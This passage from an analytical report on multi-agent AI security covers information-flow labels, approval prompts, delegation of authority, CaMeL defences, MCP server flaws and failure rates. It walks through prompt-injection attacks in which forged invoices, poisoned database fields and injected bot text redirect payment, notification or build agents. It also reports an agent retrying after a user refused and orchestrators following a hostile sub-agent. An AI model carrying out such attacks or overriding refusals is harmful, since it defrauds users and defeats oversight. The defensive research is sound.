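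With the checks on, no attack in the benchmark succeeded. Without them, 152 succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. The perfect result is partly due to how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it, which guaranteed that the labels covered every attack. A company labelling its own mailbox can't do this because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will use. The tested version also left out the restriction to yes-or-no answers, so the results don't show how well that feature works.

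FIDES blocks direct flows of data, but an observer could still infer some confidential information from the agent's actions. If the assistant emails a supplier only when a confidential credit score is low, sending the email reveals something about the score, whatever the email contains. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding most useful tool calls after the agent has read anything secret.

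A system with several agents can contain label creep by keeping sensitive data with a few of them. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this without a language model and measured lost usefulness as the share of tool calls that introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. In a star layout, an orchestrator relays the messages between agents, so it picks up the label of everything it relays and passes it on. With four sensitive calls in a 20-call task, this layout lost about 5 percentage points more usefulness than direct connections between the agents that needed to communicate.

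Connecting agents directly and adding more of them both reduced the loss, but also created more links to monitor. Five fully connected agents have 10 links, while 20 have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents also helped. No layout eliminated the loss, and Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems need a safe way to lower labels. The tasks were random graphs with only two labels, so the ranking of layouts is more informative than the exact percentages.

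Lowering a label is a deliberate exception to the rule. For example, a clerk might confirm an account number by phone so that the system could treat it as trusted. *APPA* (2026) builds such exceptions into the enforcement layer. When a check fails, the system looks for a recovery step registered in advance, such as a tool that cleans the data, instead of aborting the run. This makes the exceptions easy to audit, but a weak cleaning tool would cause hostile text to be treated as trusted.

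### Limiting which step may follow which

Labels don't stop a model from skipping a step. The assistant could prepare a payment without fetching the purchase order even if it had read nothing hostile. A graph of permitted transitions prevents this by listing which tool may follow which. For the accounts assistant, it might look like this:

```
read_mailbox      →  look_up_order
look_up_order     →  look_up_order, read_mailbox, look_up_supplier
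look_up_supplier  →  prepare_payment, send_email
prepare_payment   →  read_mailbox
send_email        →  read_mailbox
```

The model still has choices, such as looking up two orders for one invoice or returning to the mailbox for a message about a split delivery. But the graph permits only eight of the 25 possible transitions. It allows 67 sequences of eight calls that start with the mailbox, few enough for a reviewer to read them all. If any tool could follow any other, there would be 78,125. ControlValve, a defence that Jha and colleagues proposed for multi-agent systems in October 2025, enforces permitted transitions of this kind.

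The idea comes from control-flow integrity in ordinary software, which protects against attackers who corrupt a program's memory to make it jump to the wrong instructions. A tool analyses the program's code to find the legitimate jumps, and a check during the run stops any others. This analysis doesn't help with a model-directed loop, because the loop's code allows every transition. Someone who knows the job has to write the graph of allowed transitions instead, and if they leave out one that the agent needs, the check will block legitimate work.

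The graph's arrows also have to connect specific actions. A graph that only restricts which agent may follow which would have the same weakness as the Round-Robin orchestrator, whose agents took turns in a fixed order but could take any action on their turn.

Even with a good graph, an attacker can use any path the graph permits. Hidden text in an invoice can't make the assistant send an email immediately, but it can make the assistant look up an order, then a supplier, and then send the email, because the graph allows that sequence. Stopping a leak would still require a label check on the email's contents and recipient.

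### Checking a whole plan before it runs

A transition graph considers only the previous step. Some rules concern everything that has happened so far, or something that has yet to happen. Nikolaou and colleagues express such rules in temporal logic and check them against a CaMeL program before any tool runs. One of their examples is an agent that investigates security alerts and can isolate a computer from the network. Two of its rules, slightly simplified, are:

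```
Safety:      AG( isolate_computer → approval_requested )
Eventually:  AG( create_ticket → AF( resolve_ticket or escalate_ticket ) )
```

AG means "at every point on every path", and AF means "eventually, on every path". The first rule forbids the agent from isolating a computer unless it has already requested approval. The second requires the agent to later resolve every ticket it opens or pass it to the incident team.

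CaMeLoT turns the program into a finite set of states with arrows between them and records which tools have run on each path. A model checker then examines all the possible paths for one that breaks a rule. If it finds one, the planner receives that path and rewrites the program. The rejected program uses some planning but makes no tool calls, so the system has nothing to undo.

The researchers wrote seven rules and, for each, a plan that broke it. CaMeLoT rejected all seven plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. The researchers chose rules that CaMeL's checks on single calls can't express, so the comparison shows only that the extra rules work. One of the rejected plans never isolated the computer. An attacker could cause this omission by persuading an agent that an alert is false, and a rule that only forbids actions would not catch it.

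The safety rule checks that the plan requests approval, but CaMeLoT doesn't model what a tool returns. So a plan could request approval, be refused, and isolate the computer anyway without breaking the rule, unless the approval tool itself stopped the run. CaMeLoT also assumes a loop might repeat any number of times, so it sometimes rejects safe plans. On AgentDojo, it could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies. Most of the others depended on facts that exist only during the run, such as who can currently read a file.

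"Eventually" rules, such as a requirement that every ticket be closed, are harder to enforce in a model-directed loop because there is no complete plan to inspect. An open ticket doesn't show that the agent has broken the rule, no matter how long it has been open, because the agent might still close it on the next step. The orchestrator can instead refuse to let the run finish while a ticket is open, and alert a person when the run reaches its step limit.

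### Asking a person

A rule can also let a person decide, but only for some steps, since people stop reading requests that come constantly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes three tiers. Routine, reversible actions run immediately. Medium-risk actions trigger a notice and allow perhaps 30 seconds to cancel. Irreversible, risky or expensive actions wait for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) applies absolute prohibitions first, then automatic permissions, and sends whatever remains to a person. Under the three-tier scheme, the accounts assistant would fetch an order immediately, wait 30 seconds before sending a routine query to a supplier, and need the clerk's approval to release a payment.

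Evidence suggests that people approve most permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of them. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most prompts probably concern safe commands. A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. According to Hyrax, a software vendor, Anthropic's human testers caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for its automatic alternative to human approval, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

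Independent studies with ordinary users found that reviewers were more careful but still made many mistakes. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who reviewed every action approved 40% of those seven. Excluding a phone call to confirm a flight, which many people might welcome, they approved 32% of the other six, which included reading private messages and deleting a file.

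What the permission prompt shows also matters. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions make the agent copy raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, and only the file's history reveals the violation.

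They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, in one of four interfaces.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The call, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

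Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The further gain from stating the consequence might be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the adjusted difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. The better prompts also took about twice as long to read as the short description. Half the requests in the study were unsafe, and a reviewer who sees one unsafe request in a thousand would have much less reason to spend 33 seconds on each.

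Some users give up on approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough, for example by showing a command to run a script but not what the script would do.

One alternative is to ask the user to approve a whole plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) includes this among its designs for approval. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single prompts, and infers that they read plans carefully. But users may also reject harmless plans because they would do the job differently, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice an attack.

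The orchestrator also has to keep enforcing a user's refusal as the run continues. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes an interviewee who refused several requests and then watched the agent try another approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the agent was still staying within the limit they had tried to set. If the clerk refuses a payment, the system should record a rule against that payment for the rest of the run.

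### Rules and detectors

A detector estimates whether a text or an action looks malicious. Claude Code's automatic mode uses this kind of classifier. Hyrax reports that it blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It did far better than the human testers but let the other 116 through. A policy check applies a rule instead of making an estimate. If the rule forbids payments to accounts outside the supplier register, the code refuses them all, however persuasive the invoice is.

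Adding more detectors seems to close the gap. Suppose each catches 70% of attacks and their mistakes are independent:

```
one attack, five detectors:       escapes all five  =  0.3^5  =  0.2%
five attacks, one detector each:  all five caught   =  0.7^5  =  17%
```

The first result looks excellent, but the second is closer to the situation of an office with one detector on its mailbox, where a forger who sends five invoices has an 83% chance of getting at least one past it.

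The 0.2% figure also assumes that the detectors miss attacks independently, which is rarely true. Detectors often use similar models, train on the same published attacks and process the same text, so an attack that gets past one will often get past another. An attacker can also revise a message until it passes all of them. Suppose 10% of attacks take a form that none of the five can detect, and the detectors are independent on the rest. Each can still catch 70% of attacks overall, but about 10% now escape all five, roughly 40 times as many as with full independence.

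NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* reports that the company's security testers reliably defeated system-prompt instructions and second models acting as judges. Judges tend to accept routine programming commands, such as running tests or installing a package, even though these can run an attacker's code. Limits outside the model held up better. When the network allowed only approved connections, the testers had to work entirely through the agent, which slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable.

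Policy checks can fail too, because they depend on what the system has recorded. The monitor behind the consequence statements in Hossain and colleagues' study tracks which data the agent used to build each file. In a separate test, it caught 107 of 120 violations, about the same rate as Anthropic's classifier. When it could block actions, the share of attacks on one agent that did damage fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. The monitor can also return "unknown" when its records are incomplete, a warning that a detector's score doesn't provide. In this test, the system blocked actions marked "unknown" as well.

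Detectors are still useful where nobody can write an exact rule, such as when judging whether a letter to a supplier is abusive. For payments, an office can write an exact rule and use a detector as an extra alarm.

### Who writes the rules?

Developers are well placed to write rules that apply to every run, such as which accounts may receive money. But they can't know in advance that a particular user will want an auditor to see only totals, so some rules have to come from the user.

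Yan's experiment shows how that can go wrong. One group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put those choices off until later. In this group, 60% of the excessive actions went ahead, compared with 40% among people who reviewed every action. Participants had personally approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead. Setting the rules may have made them feel that the system was already protecting them, but the study can't confirm this. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to the group with rules, which weakens the comparison a little.

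A model can write the rules instead. This is safer than having a model judge each action, because a person can read the rule beforehand and code then applies it the same way every time. But the rule may be wrong. Nikolaou and colleagues asked four models to write temporal-logic rules for the 97 AgentDojo tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced entirely valid rules for 96 tasks, but GPT-4.1 nano did so for only 12. Its invalid rules often named things that didn't exist.

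They then had Haiku fill in a small set of templates, which ordinary code turned into rules. Every rule was valid, but the set of required actions exactly matched the task in only 85 of the 97 cases, and in 12 of the 16 banking tasks. The templates prevent malformed rules but don't check whether the model understood the request.

Models also make mistakes when they apply a person's rule to unfamiliar tools. Yan built a program in which Claude Sonnet 5 read each tool's description and sorted the tool into categories. When a simulated user banned a category, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that belonged to it. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced this only to 11%, because the model was confident about most of its mistakes. Its labels for what a tool does changed between runs for five of ten difficult tools.

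Yan tested only honest tool descriptions. Outside developers can write MCP tool descriptions, so a model that sorts tools by reading them is reading untrusted content. Yan advises against relying on the program alone as a security boundary. An office with five tools can avoid the problem by having a person sort them.

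## Delegation between agents: identity, trust and authority

A policy check can use only what the system has recorded, and part of that record can be lost when one agent passes work to another. Suppose the accounts office again splits its assistant into a coordinator, a mail reader, a records agent and a payments agent. The coordinator sends the payments agent a task description ("Prepare the payment for order 2210"), context such as a summary of the invoice, and a credential for the payment software. When the job ends, the payments agent sends back a report.

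The summary may carry a label showing that it came from an outsider's email. If the coordinator copies the summary into the task description but drops the label, the payments agent receives one piece of text from one sender and can't tell that a supplier wrote part of it.

### Sender, authority and content

An agent that receives a message needs to know who sent it, whose authority it carries and whether its content is trustworthy. Systems often treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to all three.

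| Question | What can answer it | For the mail reader's report on an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Who sent this message? | A login or digital signature | The mail reader |
| Whose authority does it carry? | A record of who requested the task and what they allowed | The clerk's, but only for reading email |
| Is its content trustworthy? | A record of where each part came from | No, because it repeats what the supplier wrote |

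Suppose every agent signs its messages. A forger sends an invoice with text claiming that the supplier has changed banks and that the office has already approved the new account. The mail reader then reports that the office has approved a new account. The report's valid signature proves that the mail reader sent it and that nobody altered it on the way, but is no evidence that anyone approved the account. If the coordinator accepts every signed report as fact, it will send the forger's account number to the payments agent under the clerk's authority, even though no agent has impersonated another and every login has worked correctly.

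Google had a similar problem in the code repository for its Agent Development Kit, a toolkit for building agents. РБК-Україна's *Експерти б'ють на сполох*, which relays a report by The Register, describes two kinds of bot there. One dealt with the public and had few rights. The other worked in the system that builds and tests the software, where it could read access tokens. Pillar Security found that injected text could make the public bot write a command to the privileged one. The system identified the sender correctly, but because the repository gave the public bot's account collaborator status, the privileged bot wrongly treated the command as a developer's request.

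Google fixed the problem but declined to pay a bounty because an attacker would still have needed some social engineering and a maintainer's final approval. Pillar Security recommends giving each agent its own identity with strictly limited rights.

*AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw in AgentCore, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) service. A logged-in user could send a request that ended with data formatted like a model's tool call, and the service would run the tool without calling the model. The system prompt and the model's own safeguards therefore had no effect. The login established who the user was, but the service relied on the data's format and never checked that the model had chosen the call. AWS rated the flaw's severity 8.6 out of 10 and has fixed it. An attacker could do only what the agent's tools allowed, which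 is a good reason to limit those tools and the authority they run with.

### Three ways to grant authority

The accounts office could give all four agents a shared service account, let them use the clerk's full permissions, or narrow the permissions at each handover.

| Method | What each agent's credential allows | Whom the payment log names |
|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Everything that any of the agents needs, for every supplier | The same account for every action |
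| The clerk's full permissions | Everything the clerk can do, including releasing payments | The clerk |
| Permissions narrowed at each handover | Only the agent's part of the current task | The clerk and each agent in the chain |

A shared account is easy to set up and works when an incoming email starts a run with no clerk present. But the payment software can't distinguish the mail reader from the payments agent, so only the orchestrator's list of tools prevents the mail reader from making payments. The log also can't show which agent made a request, and the office can't revoke one agent's access without stopping them all.

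An agent that runs with the clerk's full permissions can't do anything the clerk couldn't. In a large office, this prevents a clerk from using an agent to reach another department's suppliers. However, the agent can also release payments, which removes the safeguard that a clerk must release each one.

Narrowing follows a simple rule, in which an agent can pass on only authority that it already has, and should pass on only what the next agent needs:

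```
authority(next agent)  ⊆  authority(current agent)  ∩  needs(subtask)
```

Suppose order 2210 is for 40 chairs at £120 each, a total of £4,800. When the clerk asks for the payment, the system could grant the following permissions:

```
clerk                read all mail, orders and supplier records;
                     draft and release any payment
  coordinator        read mail, order and supplier record for order 2210;
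                     draft one payment for order 2210
    mail reader      read mail about order 2210
    records agent    read order 2210 and its supplier record
    payments agent   draft one payment of up to £4,800
                     to the account on record, within ten minutes
```

If hostile text causes the payments agent to request £9,000, payment to a different account or a second payment, the payment software refuses. None of the agents can release the draft. An attacker could still get a £4,800 draft for chairs that haven't arrived, because that request is within the limits. The program therefore needs its delivery check as well.

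The limits need to come from the clerk's request and the company's records. If the coordinator's model set them after reading the invoice, a forger could influence the limits as well as the payment request. The payment software must also enforce the limits. If it supports only a general permission to draft payments, the office needs a policy check before requests reach it.

Narrow permissions also interrupt some legitimate work. An invoice that covers two orders would need a second grant from the clerk. If an email can start the run without a clerk, the office has to write a standing grant in advance, perhaps one that allows drafts only for open orders.

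### What Agent2Agent authenticates

The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol deals mainly with the sender's identity. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that lists its name, address, skills and accepted login methods. The calling agent logs in through ordinary web security, for example by sending an access token with its request, and the receiving agent checks the token. The caller can use an encrypted web connection to confirm that it has reached the address on the card.

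This doesn't establish that the agent has the skills listed on its card or runs on the model it claims to use. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* cites earlier research in which spoofed Agent Cards changed which agent a system selected. The receiving system also has to decide what an authenticated caller may request. The protocol can't determine whether the clerk or a supplier wrote a particular sentence in the task. The orchestrator still has to choose which cards to accept, how much authority to attach to a task and how much to rely on the report.

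MCP, the standard for connecting agents to tools, has also strengthened its authentication. Its July 2026 version requires OAuth 2.1, a standard for giving programs limited access through tokens. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), a preview of that version based on a report by the security company Akamai, warns that the new version leaves more responsibility to developers. For example, the client now holds information about a task's state, and an attacker who manipulates it might redirect the workflow without making the token invalid.

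### How a model's name affects who gets the work

An orchestrator may also see a label naming the model each sub-agent supposedly runs on. *Trust the Brand* uses a benchmark of 1,890 tasks, built from 30 scenarios, to test how these labels affect which sub-agent the orchestrator chooses. In each task, one of four sub-agents has a private goal that could cause harm, while the other three work for the user. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so it must choose a sub-agent for every change. The threats include poisoned skills (add-on instructions and scripts for agents), hostile web pages, false memories and multi-step installations.

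Eight models acted as orchestrators in OpenCode, a program for running agents. Four of them also ran in a second program, OpenClaw, and four in a third, Pi. These 16 combinations of model and program produced 27,826 valid runs. The labels gave a sub-agent's model, its tier (frontier or cheaper), or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's model family. They could be true, false or hidden.

The false family labels had the largest effect. In OpenCode, orchestrators got a response from the risky sub-agent in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The share of tasks in which that response determined what the system did rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%. Reversing the tier labels raised the share of tasks in which the orchestrator called the risky sub-agent first from 12.3% to 33.9%, and swapping model names raised it from 21.9% to 33.5%.

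The paper attributes these shifts to the labels alone, but its design makes this hard to confirm. In all three paired examples it prints, the models behind the sub-agents change along with the labels. In the family example, the sub-agents with true labels come from several model families, while those with reversed labels are four copies of MiniMax-M2.5. If the main comparison also changed the models along with the labels, some of the jump from 25.9% to 74.6% may come from the models.

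Labels also affected how often orchestrators adopted a response that evidence contradicted. They did so 58.0% of the time with true model names and 69.9% with swapped names. The table shows how often orchestrators acted on the risky sub-agent's advice after another sub-agent had contradicted it, across all label settings.

| Orchestrator | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6% | – | 55.4% |
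| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.1% | – | 53.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.0% | 66.7% | – |
| GLM-4.7 | 86.1% | 57.7% | – |
| MiniMax-M3 | 77.7% | 48.0% | 65.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 90.9% | 83.1% |

The mean of these figures is 72.0%, the paper's headline result. It covers only runs in which someone contradicted the risky advice, which seem to be a small minority. The paper lists 760 runs in which a risky sub-agent kept its authority after a contradiction, so some of the percentages may be based on few cases. The two Kimi models have the highest rates in the table but caused the least harm by the end of their OpenCode runs.

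Asking more sub-agents helped only partly. In tasks where at least one sub-agent gave unsafe advice, consulting all four reduced the adoption of unsafe advice from 63.8% to 33.5%. But the share of tasks in which the risk spread through the system fell by only five percentage points, partly because the extra responses often supported the risky advice.

The timing of a correction mattered more. When all four sub-agents had replied and at least one had provided contradicting evidence, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected itself before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. An orchestrator also has to receive the contradiction in time. In OpenCode, it received a safer response in 65.6% of tasks, compared with only 20.0% in OpenClaw, even when OpenClaw had launched every sub-agent the orchestrator requested.

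The researchers tried three defences with MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator. The table shows the harm score at the end of the run, where higher is worse.

| Defence | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Hide the sub-agents' identities | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
| Prove that the identities are genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Require a check before acting | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

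*Trust the Brand* recommends hiding identities, which improved 20 of 24 measurements across the three programs. But final harm rose slightly in two of them, so the main evidence for this defence is better decisions during the run. Proving identities raised harm in all three programs, though the rise in OpenClaw was negligible. Harm probably rose because proof makes the orchestrator trust a sub-agent more without making its advice any safer. Another model graded the runs, and its harm scores agreed reasonably well with experts' on a sample of 96, but differences of a point or two may still be noise.

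In the accounts office, proving that the mail reader runs on a frontier model would not help either if the mail reader had just summarised a forged invoice.

### When isolated agents exchange instructions

CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes an agent's plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this protection can fail when one CaMeL agent gives work to another.

In one system, a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent all used CaMeL with GPT-5.2. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address. This instruction never reached the planners of the database agent and the coordinator, and their plans stayed the same. But the coordinator's program put the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the notification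 agent. A CaMeL agent treats the request it receives as trusted, so the notification agent's planner treated the instruction as part of its task and added the email to its plan.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Each agent followed a plan based on a request it treated as trusted, so testing the agents one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

They also prove that the weakness is general. The proof covers any hierarchy of at least two agents in which some tool returns untrusted data and the agents can use the result of one call in the next, including a call to another agent. In every such hierarchy, some user request lets untrusted data into an agent's instructions, where it can change that agent's plan even if every agent uses CaMeL. Many requests will still be safe. A coordinator that could send only fixed messages would avoid the problem but would be much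 less useful.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, separates the instruction from the data at each handover. In the accounts office, a request to add the supplier's remark to a payment draft might look like this:

```
# Each agent uses CaMeL on its own
payments_agent("Draft the payment with this note: " + supplier_note)

# Multi-CaMeL
payments_agent(
    message   = "Draft the payment with the note provided.",
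    variables = {"note": supplier_note})
```

In the second version, the payments agent's planner reads only the message. Its program can retrieve the note while it runs, but the planner never receives the note's contents. The interpreter refuses any call whose message depends on a tool's output. The interpreter also keeps the tags on the variables, so the payments agent's policies can still check who wrote the note.

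On the multi-agent version of AgentDojo, multi-CaMeL stopped all of the roughly nine attacks that had succeeded when CaMeL ran separately in each agent. All of them were cases of boundary laundering. Given the number of runs, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4% for each model on these attacks. The improvement is small because few of the benchmark's attacks crossed from one agent to another in this way. The benchmark's attacks were written for single agents, so they are a poor guide to what an attacker who targets handovers could achieve.

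The remedy reduced task success only slightly. On the industrial maintenance benchmark, the loss was 3.2 percentage points beyond that from using CaMeL in each agent. For the two strongest models, this extra loss averaged 0.85 points.

Multi-CaMeL depends more heavily on CaMeL's data tags than a single CaMeL agent does, because the tags keep untrusted text out of the next planner's instructions. A single agent's planner finishes before any untrusted text arrives, so its sequence of steps is safe even if the tags are wrong. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that their interpreter, like CaMeL's, fails to track some indirect influences on a value, which could let untrusted text reach the next planner.

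Multi-CaMeL still allows branch steering, and its guarantee covers only systems in which each sub-agent has one parent. The guarantee doesn't yet extend to agents that share memory, contact one another directly or pass work around in a circle.

### The weaknesses reported in October 2026

In October 2026, the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin published an update on weaknesses he found in MCP servers, the programs that give agents access to tools and data. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that five organisations had fixed the same type of flaw, server-side request forgery. An agent gives the server a web address or path, and the server contacts it without checking where it leads. Someone who can steer the agent can therefore make the server contact internal systems that an outsider couldn't reach, which makes the server another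 confused deputy.

Google's case is the best documented. According to Stanciuc's description of the company's advisory, the MCP Toolbox for Databases didn't restrict redirects or check the addresses they led to. The flaw (CVE-2026-14540) affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 and was rated 8.0 out of 10 for severity. Google added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges, and protection against a domain name that switches to an internal address after the check. The advisory credits Mohiuddin.

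The accounts of the other fixes come mainly from Mohiuddin himself. JPMorgan Chase had a server with two tools that fetched documents, one limited to approved sites and the other able to fetch any address it received. Mohiuddin rates that finding medium severity. Weaviate, a database company, limited one of its modules to Google's own addresses. France's interministerial digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang also fixed their servers. Mohiuddin says that five US federal servers still have unresolved findings, including one for veterans' benefit claims.

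*Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, gives a slightly different list, which omits Tangerang and adds the security company Rapid7, whose flaw (CVE-2026-97228) had a severity of only 2.7. It also includes the US government among the organisations that have acknowledged weaknesses, a stronger claim than Stanciuc's report of open findings.

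The French article describes all these cases as ways to spread malicious instructions from one agent to the next. Google's advisory shows only that a crafted path could make a server contact the wrong address. This could be the last step of such an attack, but the advisory doesn't document instructions passing between agents.

### A new class of attack?

Mohiuddin thinks attacks on these weaknesses form a distinct class, which he calls protocol pivoting. An attacker gets in through one protocol and exploits the trust between systems to reach something available only through another. For example, an agent might receive a task over MCP and pass a malicious instruction to a second agent over A2A, and the second agent might follow it because it trusts the first. In May, he argued that the problem was structural and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would make the same mistake.

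Markus Vervier of the security company X41 D-Sec, who has also studied attacks on MCP, disagrees. He considers protocol pivoting a type of prompt injection, according to *ИИ-агенты могут передавать друг другу вредоносные команды через MCP*, an article on the Russian site iXBT.

The fixes give Mohiuddin's prediction some support. JPMorgan had adapted its server from an AWS project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so its developers introduced the mistake themselves. Similar mistakes appeared at a bank, a cloud company and a French government office, which suggests that they are easy to make. To know how common they are, one would also need to know how many servers Mohiuddin examined.

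The mistake is widespread but not necessarily new. Server-side request forgery is much older than AI agents, and Google's address check would block a malicious path whether it came from a model or a person. An analysis quoted in the French article says the remedies haven't changed in 20 years either, though it credits Mohiuddin with giving defenders a name they can use.

Crossing from one protocol to another doesn't seem essential either. Triedman and colleagues tested false error reports that exploited trust between agents inside a single framework, and boundary laundering exploits trust between agents that all use the same defence. Vervier's description therefore fits the spread of instructions between agents better than Mohiuddin's does, but it doesn't fully cover the servers. A developer who sees the whole problem as prompt injection might wait for models that resist it better, but a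 server that checks every address would refuse the request even after an attacker had fooled the model.

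## Reliability: how errors spread, and how runs recover and stop

An agent can also fail when no one is attacking it. A model may misread a total, a connection may drop during a payment, or a run may continue after the work is finished. Whether such a fault ruins the run depends largely on how the orchestration layer responds.

### How small errors add up

If each step in a run succeeds independently with probability p, and one failed step ruins the result, then a run of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 98% per step, a 20-step run succeeds about two times in three.

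Now add a checker that catches 80% of the errors and lets a failed step run once more. A step succeeds if it works the first time, or if it fails, the checker notices and the second attempt works:

```
no checker:     0.98^20                             = 67%

with checker:   0.98 + (0.02 × 0.80 × 0.98)         = 0.9957 per step
                0.9957^20                           = 92%
```

This explains why long runs are fragile and why checking each step helps so much. But the assumptions rarely hold exactly.

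Errors tend to cluster. Suppose the accounts assistant gets every step right on the 90% of invoices that are clean, but gets each step right only 80% of the time on the other 10%, which are poor scans. The average is still 98% per step, but about 90% of the 20-step runs now succeed. Nearly every poor scan fails, so the office would gain more from spotting poor scans at the start than from making every step slightly better.

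Some errors are harmless. If the assistant looks up the wrong order, notices, and looks up the right one, one step has failed, strictly speaking, but the run still succeeds. If half of all errors are like this, the success rate without a checker is 82%.

The checker's 80% catch rate is the most doubtful figure. A checker that uses the same model as the worker and reads the same smudged scan may misread the total in the same way. If it catches only 30% of the worker's actual errors, the run succeeds 75% of the time instead of 92%. A retry has the same weakness because it reads the same scan. Comparing the total with the purchase order works better, since the order comes from a different source.

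Shared errors also make voting less reliable. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes using redundancy and consensus to improve reliability. If three models perform every step, each with a 2% error rate, and the majority answer is used, 98% of 20-step runs would succeed when the errors are independent. If all three models share half of those errors, only 81% would succeed.

### What goes wrong in multi-agent systems

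Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 runs of seven open-source multi-agent systems on programming, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts first read 150 runs, which averaged more than 15,000 lines, without a preset list of failures, and defined 14 types of failure from what they saw. Three annotators then labelled small batches separately and revised the definitions until they largely agreed, with a kappa score of 0.88 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

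OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full set. In a comparison with the experts' labels, it found 77% of the failures, and 83% of the failures it reported were real.

| Category | Share | Types of failure |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing earlier context (2.8%), disobeying a role (1.5%) |
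| Misalignment between agents | 32.4% | Acting against its own reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), assuming instead of asking (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent (1.9%), withholding information (0.9%) |
| Checking the work | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The figures add up to about 100%, so they are shares of all the failures found, and one run can contain several.

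The category names can mislead. The largest type under "misalignment between agents" is an agent acting against its own reasoning, which can also happen to an agent working alone. Without that type, the category's share is 19%. Most of the system-design failures could also happen to a single agent. The study has no single-agent comparison, so it can't show that using several agents caused the failures.

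The shares also depend on which models were used. In 200 of the runs, two systems used CodeLlama, a small model with 7 billion parameters, and averaged about seven types of failure per run. The same systems averaged 2.5 with the larger Qwen2.5-Coder. The totals therefore partly reflect the failures of a model that few companies would choose now.

The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites this range as the failure rate in production, but Cemri and colleagues measured it on benchmarks.

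### What changes to orchestration repaired

Cemri and colleagues then changed two of the systems while keeping the same models. ChatDev simulates a software company, with agents in roles such as chief executive, chief technology officer, programmer and reviewer. Some agents had ended discussions too early, so the new instructions let only the higher-ranking agent end them. Another version replaced ChatDev's one-way sequence with a loop that ended when the chief technology officer confirmed that the program satisfied every review, or after a maximum number of rounds.

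The other system, AG2, solved mathematics problems. Its new instructions included a section on verifying the answer. Its new arrangement added a separate verifier, the only agent that could end the conversation.

| Set-up | ChatDev, 32 programming tasks | ChatDev, HumanEval coding test | AG2 with GPT-4 | AG2 with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 89.6% | 84.8% | 84.3% |
| Improved instructions | 34.4% | 90.3% | 89.8% | 89.0% |
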